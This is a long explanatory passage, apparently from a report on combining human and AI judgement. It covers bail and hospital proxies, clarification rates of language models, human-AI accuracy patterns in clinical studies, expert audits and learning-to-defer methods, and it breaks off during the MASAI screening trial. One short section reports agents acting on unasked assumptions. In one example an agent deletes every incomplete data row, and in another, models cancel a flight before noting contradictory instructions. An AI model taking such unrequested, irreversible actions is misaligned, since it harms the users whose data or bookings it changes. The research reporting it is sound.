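Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by using differences between judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had the model pick which of them to detain until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. The model's picks prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' decisions. This is fairly strong evidence that the model ranks defendants better than judges do, but it covers only the choice of whom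 else to detain. The headline figures, including the 41.9%, are less certain because they also depend on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which the researchers had to estimate from released defendants with similar records.

Judges may also have aims besides preventing missed court dates. They may care about violent crime, racial disparities, or what jail would do to a defendant's job and children. A judge who releases a high-risk father may have judged the risk correctly and decided it was worth taking. Kleinberg and colleagues tested some of these aims in simulations. Releasing defendants according to the model's ranking reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while also reducing racial disparities. So those aims don't explain the judges' worse results, though aims that are harder to measure still might.

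### Whether discretion serves unstated aims

Among the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, judges released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. One could see these releases as mercy or as a serious error.

The argument for discretion is that no law or formula can list every aim in advance. A judge may release a mother because jail would put her children into care, and many people would approve even though the statute doesn't mention children. If a court replaces the judge with a model that predicts missed court dates, nobody considers the children.

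People can defend almost any decision by appealing to an aim that nobody wrote down. A judge might release a defendant out of concern for the defendant's children, out of tiredness, or out of a preference for defendants who resemble the judge. We can't tell which from one decision, but these motives would produce different patterns across many cases. If judges are protecting children, they should release parents more often than childless defendants with similar records, and this should hold for parents of every race and for most judges.

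Kleinberg and colleagues ran a test of this kind by building a model that used the case file to predict what a judge would decide. The model reproduces what judges usually do and leaves out whatever varies for reasons outside the file. It did better than the real judges, which suggests that what judges respond to outside the file, such as a defendant's demeanour or their own mood, mostly adds noise. However, the test scored decisions by crime, so a judge who took extra risks out of mercy would also have done worse than the model. The result is therefore stronger evidence against judges having special insight into risk than against their having other aims.

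*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* suggests two signs that a judge has only weak preferences about the legally relevant facts: irrelevant factors have more influence on the judge's decisions, and a statistician can predict the decisions before the judge has heard the case. The paper examines this question using half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges. Early predictability is a useful warning sign but doesn't prove indifference, since a judge who applies a clear rule to simple cases is also predictable.

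Researchers can also give judges invented cases and vary one detail. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about a defendant's offence, criminal history and social background, and some also saw an estimate of the risk of reoffending. Without the estimate, the probability of incarceration was 59.5% for affluent defendants and 45.8% for relatively poor ones. With it, the figures were 44.4% and 61.2%. Perhaps judges who didn't see the estimate held an affluent defendant's advantages against him, while those who saw it were thinking about risk and treated poverty as a sign of danger. This is a guess, but it is hard to think of one stable aim that would produce both patterns. Adding a prediction to a procedure can therefore change what the people in it are trying to do.

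The most direct test is to measure the unstated aim. In the hospital programme, doctors could have corrected for the software's mistake by enrolling the sickest patients among those with similar scores. The patients who enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, a random draw from the same score bands would have given 3.4%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 6.4%. So the doctors' discretion did not direct the programme towards sicker patients, which counts against that aim. They may have had other unstated aims, such as choosing people who seemed likely to benefit or to accept the offer, and administrative rules also limited who could enrol.

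### Goals given to language models in words

A scoring model needs a numerical target, but a language model can take its goal in words. A hospital could ask one to find "the patients who most need extra help", and the model could consider things that a spending forecast leaves out, such as whether a patient lives alone. The hospital is then less tempted to predict spending just because the data exist. But the instruction could mean the sickest patients, those most likely to get worse, or those whom a nurse could help most. If the model uses one of these meanings and the hospital isn't told which, the hospital is again relying on a proxy, but one that nobody chose. The model might also use a different meaning the next day.

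People often ask for clarification when an instruction is unclear. In an example from *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), someone who hears "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets asks which jacket. The paper cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models asked for clarification less often than people did. Those studies are now old, and more recent experiments mostly compare models with each other.

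Models can notice that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 had more than one valid reading. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified around 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the questions, the models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. In explaining why a question was ambiguous, people often pointed to unclear scope, such as whether a question about where fighting happened in the First World War meant a continent or a single battle. Models pointed to this much less often. The newest models in the study were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, so its exact rates are out of date.

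Newer models ask somewhat more often. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The researchers removed details from clear questions and scored each report on how well it answered the original question. On the vaguest versions, an agent based on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, depending on the question set, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Their scores on these versions fell by 26% to 65%.

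The reports' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so the reports did not look any worse. One question concerned a drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When Wen and colleagues removed the mention of the operation, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who checked only the sources would probably not have caught this. Stating an assumption did not reliably help. Agents that stated one usually lost more points than agents that noticed nothing missing, perhaps because agents noticed only the most serious gaps.

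When a model guesses what a user wants without saying so, it does more damage if it can also act. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests programming agents, gives the example of an agent that takes "clean up" to mean deleting every incomplete row of data. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of almost identical tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a flaw that should have made the agent refuse or ask. A model passed a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so acting at random would succeed at most 25% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On ambiguous instructions, the highest score was 53.3%.

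The tasks with conflicting constraints come closest to a real conflict between aims. On average, models completed 90% of the sound versions of these tasks but held back on only 41% of the contradictory ones. In one case, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Liu and colleagues also found that models were no more likely to hold back when a task would change something than when it only asked for information. Newer models may well score better.

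Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't solve the problem. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a clarification strategy more than doubled the length of conversations on one set of questions and lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 59.8%. *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that in software tasks, performance often levels off or declines as an agent asks more questions, while the burden on the user grows. Training seems to work better than instructions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompting alone made models either ask about everything or ask questions too vague to be useful. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

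Most of these experiments involve missing details, which the user could supply. A conflict between aims is different, because the user may have no right to resolve it. If a model asks a nurse whether "most need" means the sickest patients or those who would benefit most, the nurse's answer will set hospital policy for that day. The hospital should settle the question before anyone uses the system.

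### Writing the goal down

The organisation should begin by writing down its aim as a result for people, before looking at what data it has. For the hospital, this might be "offer the programme to the patients whose health it will improve most". To check the wording, two members of staff can separately rank the same ten patient files. If their rankings differ a lot, they may be reading the aim differently, and the wording probably needs to be more specific. A language model can also rank the files several times, stating each time how it interpreted the aim.

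The next step is to name the proxy exactly. Calling it "total medical spending next year" rather than "risk score" makes its distance from the aim obvious. The description should also include the people whose outcomes are missing, such as defendants in jail or applicants the bank refused. The organisation can then take people with the same score and compare them on a measure closer to the aim. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with blood pressure and laboratory results as well as diagnoses, and found on these measures too that Black patients were in worse health at the same score.

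Each aim the proxy leaves out should be listed, with a decision about how to handle it. The developer can add the aim to the target, as the manufacturer did with health. The organisation can set a limit, for instance on how far release rates may differ between racial groups. Or it can leave the aim to a person's judgement. That person then has to record which aim justified each departure from the model, because otherwise nobody can later check whether the departures served the aim.

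Finally, the organisation has to name who settles conflicts between aims. In the table above, switching the target from total costs to chronic conditions raises the share of illness covered from 10.5% to 14.8% and lowers the share of costs covered from 16.5% to 12.1%. The better target depends on whether the programme exists mainly to improve health or to save money. The hospital's leadership should decide this and publish its reasons. Otherwise, the software's developer will in effect decide it when choosing what to predict.

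## Testing whether the pair can beat its better member

Once an organisation has settled what counts as a right answer, it can use past cases to test whether pairing a person with a machine would help. For each case it needs the person's first judgement, the machine's output, the final decision and the right answer. The person must commit to the first judgement before seeing the machine's output, because otherwise nobody can tell what they would have decided alone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the cases must be representative. If half the test cases are difficult but only one in fifty is difficult in ordinary work, the results may not hold there.

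Before deployment there are no final decisions to look up, so the organisation has to run a small trial. Staff judge a set of old cases alone, see the machine's output for each one, and decide again. The trial should follow the planned procedure as closely as possible, because a radiologist who has just written down "no fracture" may defend that answer more stubbornly than one who saw the machine's mark first.

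### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Campagner and colleagues sort such cases into eight patterns by whether the person, the machine and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0), in that order. In pattern 101, for example, the person was right at first, the machine was wrong, and the final decision was right. The table shows the counts from a study in which 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, first alone and then with the output of a simulated AI system.

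| Pattern | What happened | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 82 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the radiologist changed to the right answer | 1 |
| 010 | The radiologist wrongly kept their own view against the machine | 238 |
| 011 | The radiologist rightly switched to the machine's view | 46 |
| 100 | The radiologist wrongly switched to the machine's view | 21 |
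| 101 | The radiologist rightly kept their own view against the machine | 202 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the radiologist changed to a wrong answer | 11 |
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 947 |

The radiologists alone were right in 1,181 of the 1,548 readings (76.3%), the sum of the rows that start with 1. The machine alone was right in 1,242 (80.2%) and the pair in 1,196 (77.3%). The machine's help made the radiologists one percentage point more accurate, but the pair gave 46 fewer right answers than the machine alone.

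Most of that loss comes from the 507 readings in which the radiologist's initial answer differed from the machine's. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of these and were wrong 238 times and right 202 times. They switched to the machine's answer in the other 67 and were right 46 times. They got 248 of the 507 right, whereas they would have got 284 right by always copying the machine. That difference accounts for 36 of the 46 lost answers. The other ten come from readings in which the two answers initially matched, where the radiologists abandoned a right answer 11 times and a wrong one once.

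### The condition for synergy

The same bookkeeping works for any joint procedure. The pair gains on the machine whenever the pair is right and the machine wrong (101 and 001), and loses to it whenever the reverse happens (010 and 110). Writing Pr for the share of cases with a given pattern, the two differences in accuracy are:

- pair minus machine = Pr(101) + Pr(001) − Pr(010) − Pr(110)
- pair minus person = Pr(011) + Pr(001) − Pr(100) − Pr(110)

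Synergy means that both differences are above zero. Now suppose the final decision never departs from a judgement that the person and the machine share. Patterns 001 and 110 then disappear, and synergy occurs exactly when

Pr(101) > Pr(010) and Pr(011) > Pr(100).

Campagner and colleagues call the first inequality Human Correction and the other Algorithmic Correction. When the person and the machine disagree, the person has to be right more often than wrong in the cases where the final decision sides with them, and the same must hold for the machine. If people do sometimes abandon an answer they share with the machine, Pr(101) − Pr(010) and Pr(011) − Pr(100) must each exceed Pr(110) − Pr(001), the net accuracy lost by doing so.

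The knee study met the Algorithmic Correction condition, 46 to 21, but not the Human Correction condition, 202 to 238. When the machine is more accurate than the person, as it was here, and the pair keeps every answer they agree on, it is enough to check Human Correction, because a pair that beats the machine also beats the person.

These conditions follow from counting, so no experiment could refute them, and they don't explain why people settle disagreements well or badly. An organisation can use them to find where its procedure loses correct answers. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of a radiology company, describes the practical difficulty in Knowable Magazine: the radiologist has to accept the AI's view whenever it is right and dismiss it whenever it is wrong. Synergy doesn't require the radiologist to do this every time.

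### How much there is to gain

In the knee study, at least one of the radiologist and the machine was right in 94.6% of readings. This is the ceiling for any procedure that picks one of their two answers, because both were wrong in the rest. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves a general version of this for any number of people and machines. He uses the ceiling as the benchmark to beat, so by that standard no picking rule can achieve complementarity. Most research, including that of Campagner and colleagues, compares the pair with its better member. This is a lower bar and usually a more practical one, because a hospital could use the machine alone but can't know in advance who will be right.

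The best accuracy possible from choosing between the person's answer and the machine's is the share of cases in which at least one is right. This ceiling is easy to compute from the person's first judgements, the machine's outputs and the correct answers. A low ceiling can show early on that choosing between them would add little. If the machine is right in 85% of cases and at least one party is right in 86%, even perfect choices would add only one percentage point to the machine's accuracy, and real choices would probably lose some of that gain.

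A high ceiling is much weaker evidence. If the radiologists were replaced with a coin that was right in half of the cases the machine gets wrong, at least one of the two would still be right in 90.1% of readings. A better check is how often the person is right when the machine is wrong. The radiologists were right in 73% of the readings that the machine got wrong (223 of 306), compared with 77% of those it got right. The two sets of errors were therefore almost unrelated, which should have made the radiologists quite useful. But the AI system was simulated, and a real one might well fail on the same blurred scans that radiologists misread.

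### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues applied the same count to six more sets of medical readings. In every study, the clinicians judged each case alone before seeing the AI's output. The percentages below come from the published counts.

| Task | AI system | Person | Machine | Pair | Kept own view: right / wrong | Switched to the machine: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
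| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Simulated | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Bleeding risk on bowel video | Simulated | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | Simulated | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | Simulated | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
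| Spinal fractures on X-ray | Real | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Colorectal lesions | Real | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

Three of the seven show synergy: ulcerative colitis, spinal fractures and colorectal lesions. That is more than the pooled experiments of Vaccaro and colleagues would suggest. The clinicians alone were more accurate than the machine in all three and less accurate in the other four.

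Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine can make people stop correcting it. The counts don't fit that explanation very well. In the four failures, clinicians kept their own view in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and they wrongly held out far more often than they wrongly gave in. A simpler explanation is that the better the machine is, the fewer cases there are where readers are right to hold out. In the ECG study, the machine was right in 173 of 256 disagreements, so a reader who held out in a random selection of them would be wrong about two times in three. To do better, readers have to hold out mainly where the machine is wrong.

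People can also use advice rather badly and still produce synergy. In the colitis study, when the clinicians had been wrong and the machine was right, they rejected its advice 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. The pair still did better partly because the clinicians were right 494 times when they kept their own answer against the machine's advice. The pair gave 70 more right answers than the clinicians alone, but a net 37 of these came from cases where the clinicians' first judgement and the machine's had both been right or both been wrong. The clinicians may have noticed more on their second look at the video. A control group that looked twice without the machine would show how much of the gain came from the machine.

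The colorectal study is the largest and the best documented. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) asked 21 endoscopists to judge 504 video clips of lesions from real colonoscopies. The endoscopists mainly had to decide whether each lesion was an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They judged every clip first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. Laboratory analysis of the tissue established the correct diagnosis.

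The endoscopists handled disagreements with the device well because they could roughly tell when to trust it. Its label changed from frame to frame in the video, and a steadier label suggested higher confidence. When the device's apparent confidence was very high, it was right 91% of the time, and endoscopists who had disagreed with it switched to its diagnosis in 89% of cases. When its apparent confidence was very low, it was right 67% of the time, and they switched in 28%. The device did not explain its diagnoses, so visible signs of uncertainty may matter more than explanations.

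The size of the synergy depends, though, on how one scores readings in which the endoscopist got no usable answer from the device. The 72.9% figure counts the device as wrong whenever an endoscopist found its output unclear or did not notice it, which happened in about 14% of readings. Excluding those readings raises the device's accuracy to 84.9%. An automatic reading of the same output, with unclear cases still counted as errors, gives 79.3%, which shrinks the pair's lead over its better member from 3.4 points to 0.9. If the device had guessed in the unclear cases and been right half the time, it would have scored about 80.0%, almost level with the pair. Counting unclear cases as errors makes sense for a clinic that needs an answer on every lesion, but a clinic that could make the device guess would have much less reason to expect synergy.

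The other studies also have weaknesses. Five of the seven used simulated AI systems, including all four in which synergy failed to appear. Both real systems produced synergy, but both were also less accurate than the clinicians. Either difference could explain the synergy, and seven studies are too few to tell which does. Nobody varied the AI's accuracy while holding everything else constant, and Campagner and colleagues say that theirs was not a controlled experiment. Some of the counts also don't match the study descriptions. Twelve radiologists reading 120 knee scans would give 1,440 readings, not 1,548. The 21 ECG readers with 20 tracings would give 420, not 840, and the seven orthopaedists with 12 spinal films would give 84, not 288. The nine-point gain on spinal fractures, the largest in the table, is thus based on only 12 images and an inconsistent count.

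A difference between the pair and the machine can also be due to chance. Only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. In the small-bowel study there were 699 of these. The pair was right in 339 and the machine in 360, a split that a fair coin could easily produce, so the result is closer to a tie than to a failure. An organisation planning its own test should expect to need many cases. If exactly one of the two is right in one case out of ten, then 1,000 cases give only 100 useful ones, and even a 60–40 split among those could be luck, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

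### Whether experts add information

When a trial fails, the person may have had nothing to add, or the procedure may have failed to use what they knew. The person's accuracy alone can't settle which, because someone can know something useful and still judge badly overall. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) designed a test for whether people have something to add in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, and tried it on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin.

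Alur and colleagues counted an admission as right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days. By this measure the doctors were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients in danger, compared with 99% for the doctors. A hospital that looked only at these figures might conclude that it didn't need the doctors' judgement.

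The audit compares patients whom the score cannot tell apart. Suppose two patients match on all nine facts, the doctors admitted one and sent the other home, and only one of them turned out to need admission. If the doctors had no other information, they would pick the right patient in about half of such pairs. The audit tests the hypothesis *Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*, which means that among patients with the same recorded facts *X*, the doctor's decision *Ŷ* carries no information about the outcome *Y*.

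Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 such pairs and calculated how swapping the two decisions in each would affect accuracy. In most pairs a swap made no difference, because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Swapping made the decisions less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in 2. Luck would almost never produce such a lopsided result, so the doctors were using something outside the nine facts. It may have been whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't included in the score.

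The doctors' extra information looks modest. They made about 40 fewer errors among 2,000 patients (two percentage points) than if their decisions had been assigned at random within each pair of similar patients. They may know more than this shows, because they admitted 86% of patients and so rarely made different decisions about the two patients in a pair.

A positive result also applies only to the facts included in the test. It rules out matching the doctors with a better formula for the same nine facts, but a model that also had the patient's list of medicines might remove part of their advantage. Alur and colleagues also acknowledge that a decision can influence the outcome used to judge it. A patient already in a hospital bed may be more likely to get urgent treatment, which would make the decision to admit them look right. This is less of a concern here because a specialist, not the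 emergency doctor, usually decided on the treatment, and the researchers could see which discharged patients came back.

Matching works for nine simple facts but not for images, since no two X-rays are identical. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) therefore look for groups of cases within which no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than by giving every case the same prediction. Formally, a group *S* qualifies if |Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ *α* for every model *f* of that type, where *α* is a small number and Cov is covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. If the experts' judgements still track the outcome inside such a group, they add information that those models miss. In an X-ray task, Alur and colleagues found that physicians' judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients,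 even though physicians were not more accurate than the models on average.

Most organisations could run a simpler version. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) compares the best score anyone could reach from the machine's evidence alone with the best score after adding the person's unaided decision. An analyst fits one model without the person's unaided decisions and another with them, then tests both on new cases. If the second model does better, the person is adding something, though it may not be a fact that the machine lacks. A poorly trained model can miss patterns in its own data that an experienced person sees, and a better model might then make the person's contribution unnecessary.

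### Whether the information would change a decision

An expert can pass such an audit and still not improve decisions. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that extra information helps only if it could change what someone does. Suppose a model gives a woman a 20% risk of breast cancer, and a radiologist's reading would raise this to 50% in a quarter of such cases and lower it to 10% in the rest. A screening programme that treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless recall will recall anyone whose risk is above 5%. It will recall her at either 10% or 50%, so the reading has no value for that decision.

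A programme that treats a missed cancer as only five times as bad as a needless recall has a threshold of about 17%, so the same reading can now change its decision. At a risk of 10%, recalling a woman results in 0.9 needless recalls on average, while clearing her does as much harm as 0.5 needless recalls. The reading therefore avoids the equivalent of 0.4 needless recalls in three-quarters of cases, or 0.3 per woman, which the programme can compare with the price of the radiologist's time. Shah and colleagues call this quantity boundary regret and prove that it equals the value of consulting the person.

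They also estimated it for five radiologists who each judged five conditions on 500 chest X-rays. They looked at the tenth of cases in which a radiologist disagreed most strongly with the model, where a second opinion would seem most valuable. When misses and false alarms were weighted equally, the radiologist's view would have left the best action unchanged in 11% of these cases. The figure was 28% when misses were weighted five times as heavily, and 97% when false alarms were. Only the weights differed between the three calculations, not what the radiologists knew, so an organisation should run its audit with the weights it has settled on and repeat it if they change.

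### Ways a test can mislead

Medical datasets often take the majority opinion of several experts as the truth, which inflates the measured accuracy of any of those experts who also take part in the test. If five radiologists vote on each film and four of them split two against two, the fifth radiologist's vote decides the "truth", so the fifth is automatically marked right. If this happens in 10% of films, and the fifth radiologist is actually right in half of them, the test overstates that radiologist's accuracy by five percentage points. Shah and colleagues avoided this by scoring each radiologist only against the other four. But when all the radiologists make the same mistake, a machine that reads the film correctly is still marked wrong. A laboratory result or a later outcome is a better standard where one exists.

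Researchers often recruit students or trainees because professionals are expensive, but the two groups may gain very different amounts from AI support. In the colorectal study, it raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 61% among less experienced endoscopists and by only 15% among experts. A trial with trainees alone would have overstated the benefit to an expert clinic. Such a trial could also understate the benefit, since trainees may lack the knowledge that experts would use to catch the machine's errors.

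Finally, many tests deprive people of the information that gives them their advantage. Reverberi and colleagues showed endoscopists short clips, but in a real colonoscopy endoscopists can steer the camera to see a lesion from another angle. If the emergency doctors had seen only the nine facts in the risk score, they could have passed the audit only by luck. An organisation can avoid this problem by letting staff decide real cases as they normally do while the machine runs with its output hidden. It can then use their first judgements to measure the ceiling and run the audit before the machine has influenced anyone. It will still need a trial with the output visible to learn how staff settle disagreements with the machine.

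## Dividing the cases between person and machine

In the clinical studies above, much of the lost accuracy came from disagreements that people settled badly. Deferral avoids these disagreements by sending each case either to the machine alone or to a person, so nobody has to weigh two answers. Researchers have seldom tested this arrangement. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* points out that only three of the 106 experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided the work according to each party's strengths.

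### From a confidence threshold to a comparison of costs

The simplest deferral rule is to accept the machine's answer when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise ask a person. A bank might let a model decide loan applications when the model is at least 90% sure and send the rest to loan officers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to work from 1957 on programs that may decline to answer.

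This rule ignores how good the person is. If the model is 80% sure about an application, and officers are right on only 70% of applications like it, the rule hands the case to the worse judge. A better rule sends a case to a person when

Giving a case to a person rather than a machine is worthwhile when the expected cost of the person's errors, plus the cost of the person's time, is less than the expected cost of the machine's errors. The expected cost is the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of an error.

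Suppose a wrong decision costs €100 and an officer's review costs €10. On a case where the machine has a 30% chance of error and the officer 15%, the machine's expected cost is €30 and the officer's is €15 + €10 = €25, so the officer should decide. If the review cost €20, the machine should decide, even though the officer is more accurate. If misses and false alarms do different amounts of harm, the bank has to estimate their costs separately.

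Now take 1,000 cases, of which 700 are routine and 300 are difficult.

| Who decides | Right on 700 routine cases | Right on 300 difficult cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 686 (98%) | 210 (70%) | 896 |
| Person alone | 665 (95%) | 255 (85%) | 920 |
| Machine on routine cases, person on difficult ones | 686 | 255 | 941 |

Deferral gets 45 more cases right than the machine alone and 21 more than the person alone, and the person handles 300 cases instead of 1,000. At the prices above, errors and reviews together cost €10,400 with the machine alone, €18,000 with the person alone and €8,900 with deferral.

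Deferral improves on the machine only in the difficult cases, where each percentage point of the person's accuracy adds three right answers. If that accuracy falls from 85% to 70%, deferral produces 896 right answers, the same as the machine alone, and the organisation pays for 300 reviews with no overall gain in accuracy. At €10 per review, asking the person is worthwhile only if they are right on more than 80% of the difficult cases.

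### Learning when to defer

The example assumes that someone can tell routine cases from difficult ones in advance and knows how accurate the person and the machine are on each kind. Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate this from past cases by training a model to give answers, together with a rule for which cases to hand to the person. Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018 and, according to Mou and colleagues, showed that a rule can be more accurate and fairer when it accounts for the particular expert's strengths and biases.

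Let *x* be the recorded facts of a case, *y* the right answer and *m* the person's answer. If every error costs the same and the person's time is free, the best rule defers when

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max<sub>*k*</sub> P(*y* = *k* | *x*).

The left side is the chance that the person is right on a case with those facts, and the right side is the chance that the machine's best answer is right. The left side can be larger even when the machine models the recorded facts perfectly, because *m* may reflect something that isn't in *x*. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) gives the usual objective as prediction error plus the cost of human intervention, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) allows the costs to vary by case and by expert.

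It is hard to train a model directly to make the fewest errors, because most small adjustments leave the number of errors unchanged and so don't show which way to adjust it next. Learning-to-defer methods therefore minimise a smoother substitute for the number of errors. Mozannar and Sontag proposed an influential substitute in 2020 that treats "ask the person" as one more possible answer. A model that sorts X-rays into "disease" and "no disease" gets this third option. For each past X-ray, training raises the score of the right answer and, if the person was right, also raises the score of asking. On a new X-ray, the model defers if asking has the highest score. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the ideal solution to the substitute problem also minimises the errors of the person and machine together.

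That guarantee concerns an ideal solution, which real data and real models only approximate. Campagner and colleagues also report De Toni and colleagues' finding that achieving complementarity through deferral is computationally intractable in general, so no practical method can be expected to find the best arrangement for every problem. This is consistent with the simple formula, which takes both probabilities as known. An organisation can still find a good rule, but it has to test it on new cases to learn how good it is.

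The methods need past cases for which the organisation recorded the facts, the right answer and the person's answer. The person's answers are often the scarcest. If an officer got 17 of 20 difficult cases right, their estimated accuracy on such cases is 85%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. That range includes the 70% at which deferral gains nothing. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that works when some expert answers are missing and also controls how much work each expert receives.

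An expert's accuracy also changes over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Per 1,000 healthy women, that is a rise from 173 false alarms to 283. Their method tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and sends the expert fewer cases when accuracy drops. In tests with simulated experts, it beat ordinary learning to defer on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The method also depends on quick feedback about outcomes, and a cancer that a radiologist misses may not come to light for two years.

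When several people are available, the rule must also choose whom to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested this on images with added random noise, using real human labels and a small penalty for each consultation. The learned rule consulted more accurate experts than a plain confidence threshold did. But the threshold rule picked its expert at random, so the result is better evidence about choosing whom to ask than about choosing when to ask.

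Even a perfect deferral rule can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the right answer depends on two facts, one available only to the machine and the other only to the person. Whoever gets the case has to guess the missing fact. Such cases call for merging the two judgements instead of choosing between them.

### Automate, delegate or disclose

An organisation that hands a case to a person must also decide whether to show that person the machine's estimate. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, treat the two choices together. Their method needs one curve, *V*(*x*), which gives the share of cases that people get right when they see a calibrated machine estimate *x* of the probability that the answer is "true". The machine alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The organisation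 should automate the cases where that probability exceeds *V*(*x*).

To measure the curve, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 Americans each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw an estimate of the chance that each statement was true from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. When the estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, well above the machine's 50%. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied it. The researchers then tested several arrangements on new participants.

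| Arrangement | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything without the estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with the estimate | 74.9% |

People who saw the AI's estimate on every statement did slightly worse than the AI alone. Dividing the statements between the same AI and the same participants did better than either alone, which is synergy, although the margin over the AI was only 1.6 points. It also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the estimates for the statements left to them added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Those estimates were close to 50% and gave them little information.

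Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper on radiologists. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), they recommend giving cases either to humans or to AI, but rarely to a human with AI assistance, unless radiologists can learn to use the AI's information better. The agreement between the two papers is some reason to think the pattern isn't limited to amateurs checking facts online.

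The method is also easy to apply for an organisation that already shows staff a calibrated estimate. It can draw the curve from its own records and use it to predict how other arrangements would perform. In the experiment, the predictions came within 1.6 points of the results.

The right division changes as models improve. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly with web search. They predict that people would still beat it on 13.9% of statements, but by so little that the best division would hardly improve on the AI alone. This prediction uses the curve measured in 2024, and professional fact-checkers might have more to add.

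### The Swedish screening trial

The MASAI trial is the strongest test of dividing cases in real medical care, although its software determined how many radiologists read each scan and never decided a case alone. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had AI-supported screening, and half had the usual reading by two radiologists.

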